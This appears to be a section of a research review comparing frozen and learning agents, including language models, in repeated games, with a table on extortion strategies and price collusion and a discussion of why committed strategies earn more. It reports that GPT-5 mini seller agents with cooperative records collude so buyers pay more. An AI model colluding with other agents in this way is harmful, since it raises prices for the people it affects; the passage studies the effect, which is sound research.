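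### Who adapts and who gets the surplus

| Pairing | How each side adapts | Who earns more |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen network and an agent in training (Weis and colleagues) | One within 100 rounds, the other over many games | The agent in training |
| Two extorters in training (Weis and colleagues) | Both within and across games | Neither, if cooperation lasts |
| Frozen GPT-OSS-120B or GPT-5 nano and Qwen in training (Piche and colleagues) | One within 10 rounds at most, Qwen over many games | Qwen |
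| Frozen Advantage Alignment agent and a model in training (Piche and colleagues) | One answers greed within the game, the other learns over many games | Neither |
| Fast naive colluder and slow robust colluder (Luo and colleagues) | One learns 100 times as fast as the other | The slow seller |
| Two GPT-5 mini sellers with cooperative records (Luo and colleagues) | Both within 50 rounds | Neither; buyers pay more |

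In the three unequal pairings, the side that had prepared for the encounter, or started with the stronger strategy, earned more than the side that adjusted to it during play. Changing slowly wasn't enough by itself to earn more, since the frozen language models never changed their weights and still lost, and the slow naive colluder earned less than the fast one against the same robust rival.

A fixed strategy helps a player when the opponent's best reply to it also benefits that player. A Stackelberg leader gets the same advantage by committing first. Extortion and tit-for-tat both have this property, but extortion gives the committed player a larger share.

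The advantage disappears if neither agent will adjust. Two slow, robust colluders earned 0.24 each per round, barely more than the competitive profit, while two fast, naive colluders earned 0.28 each.
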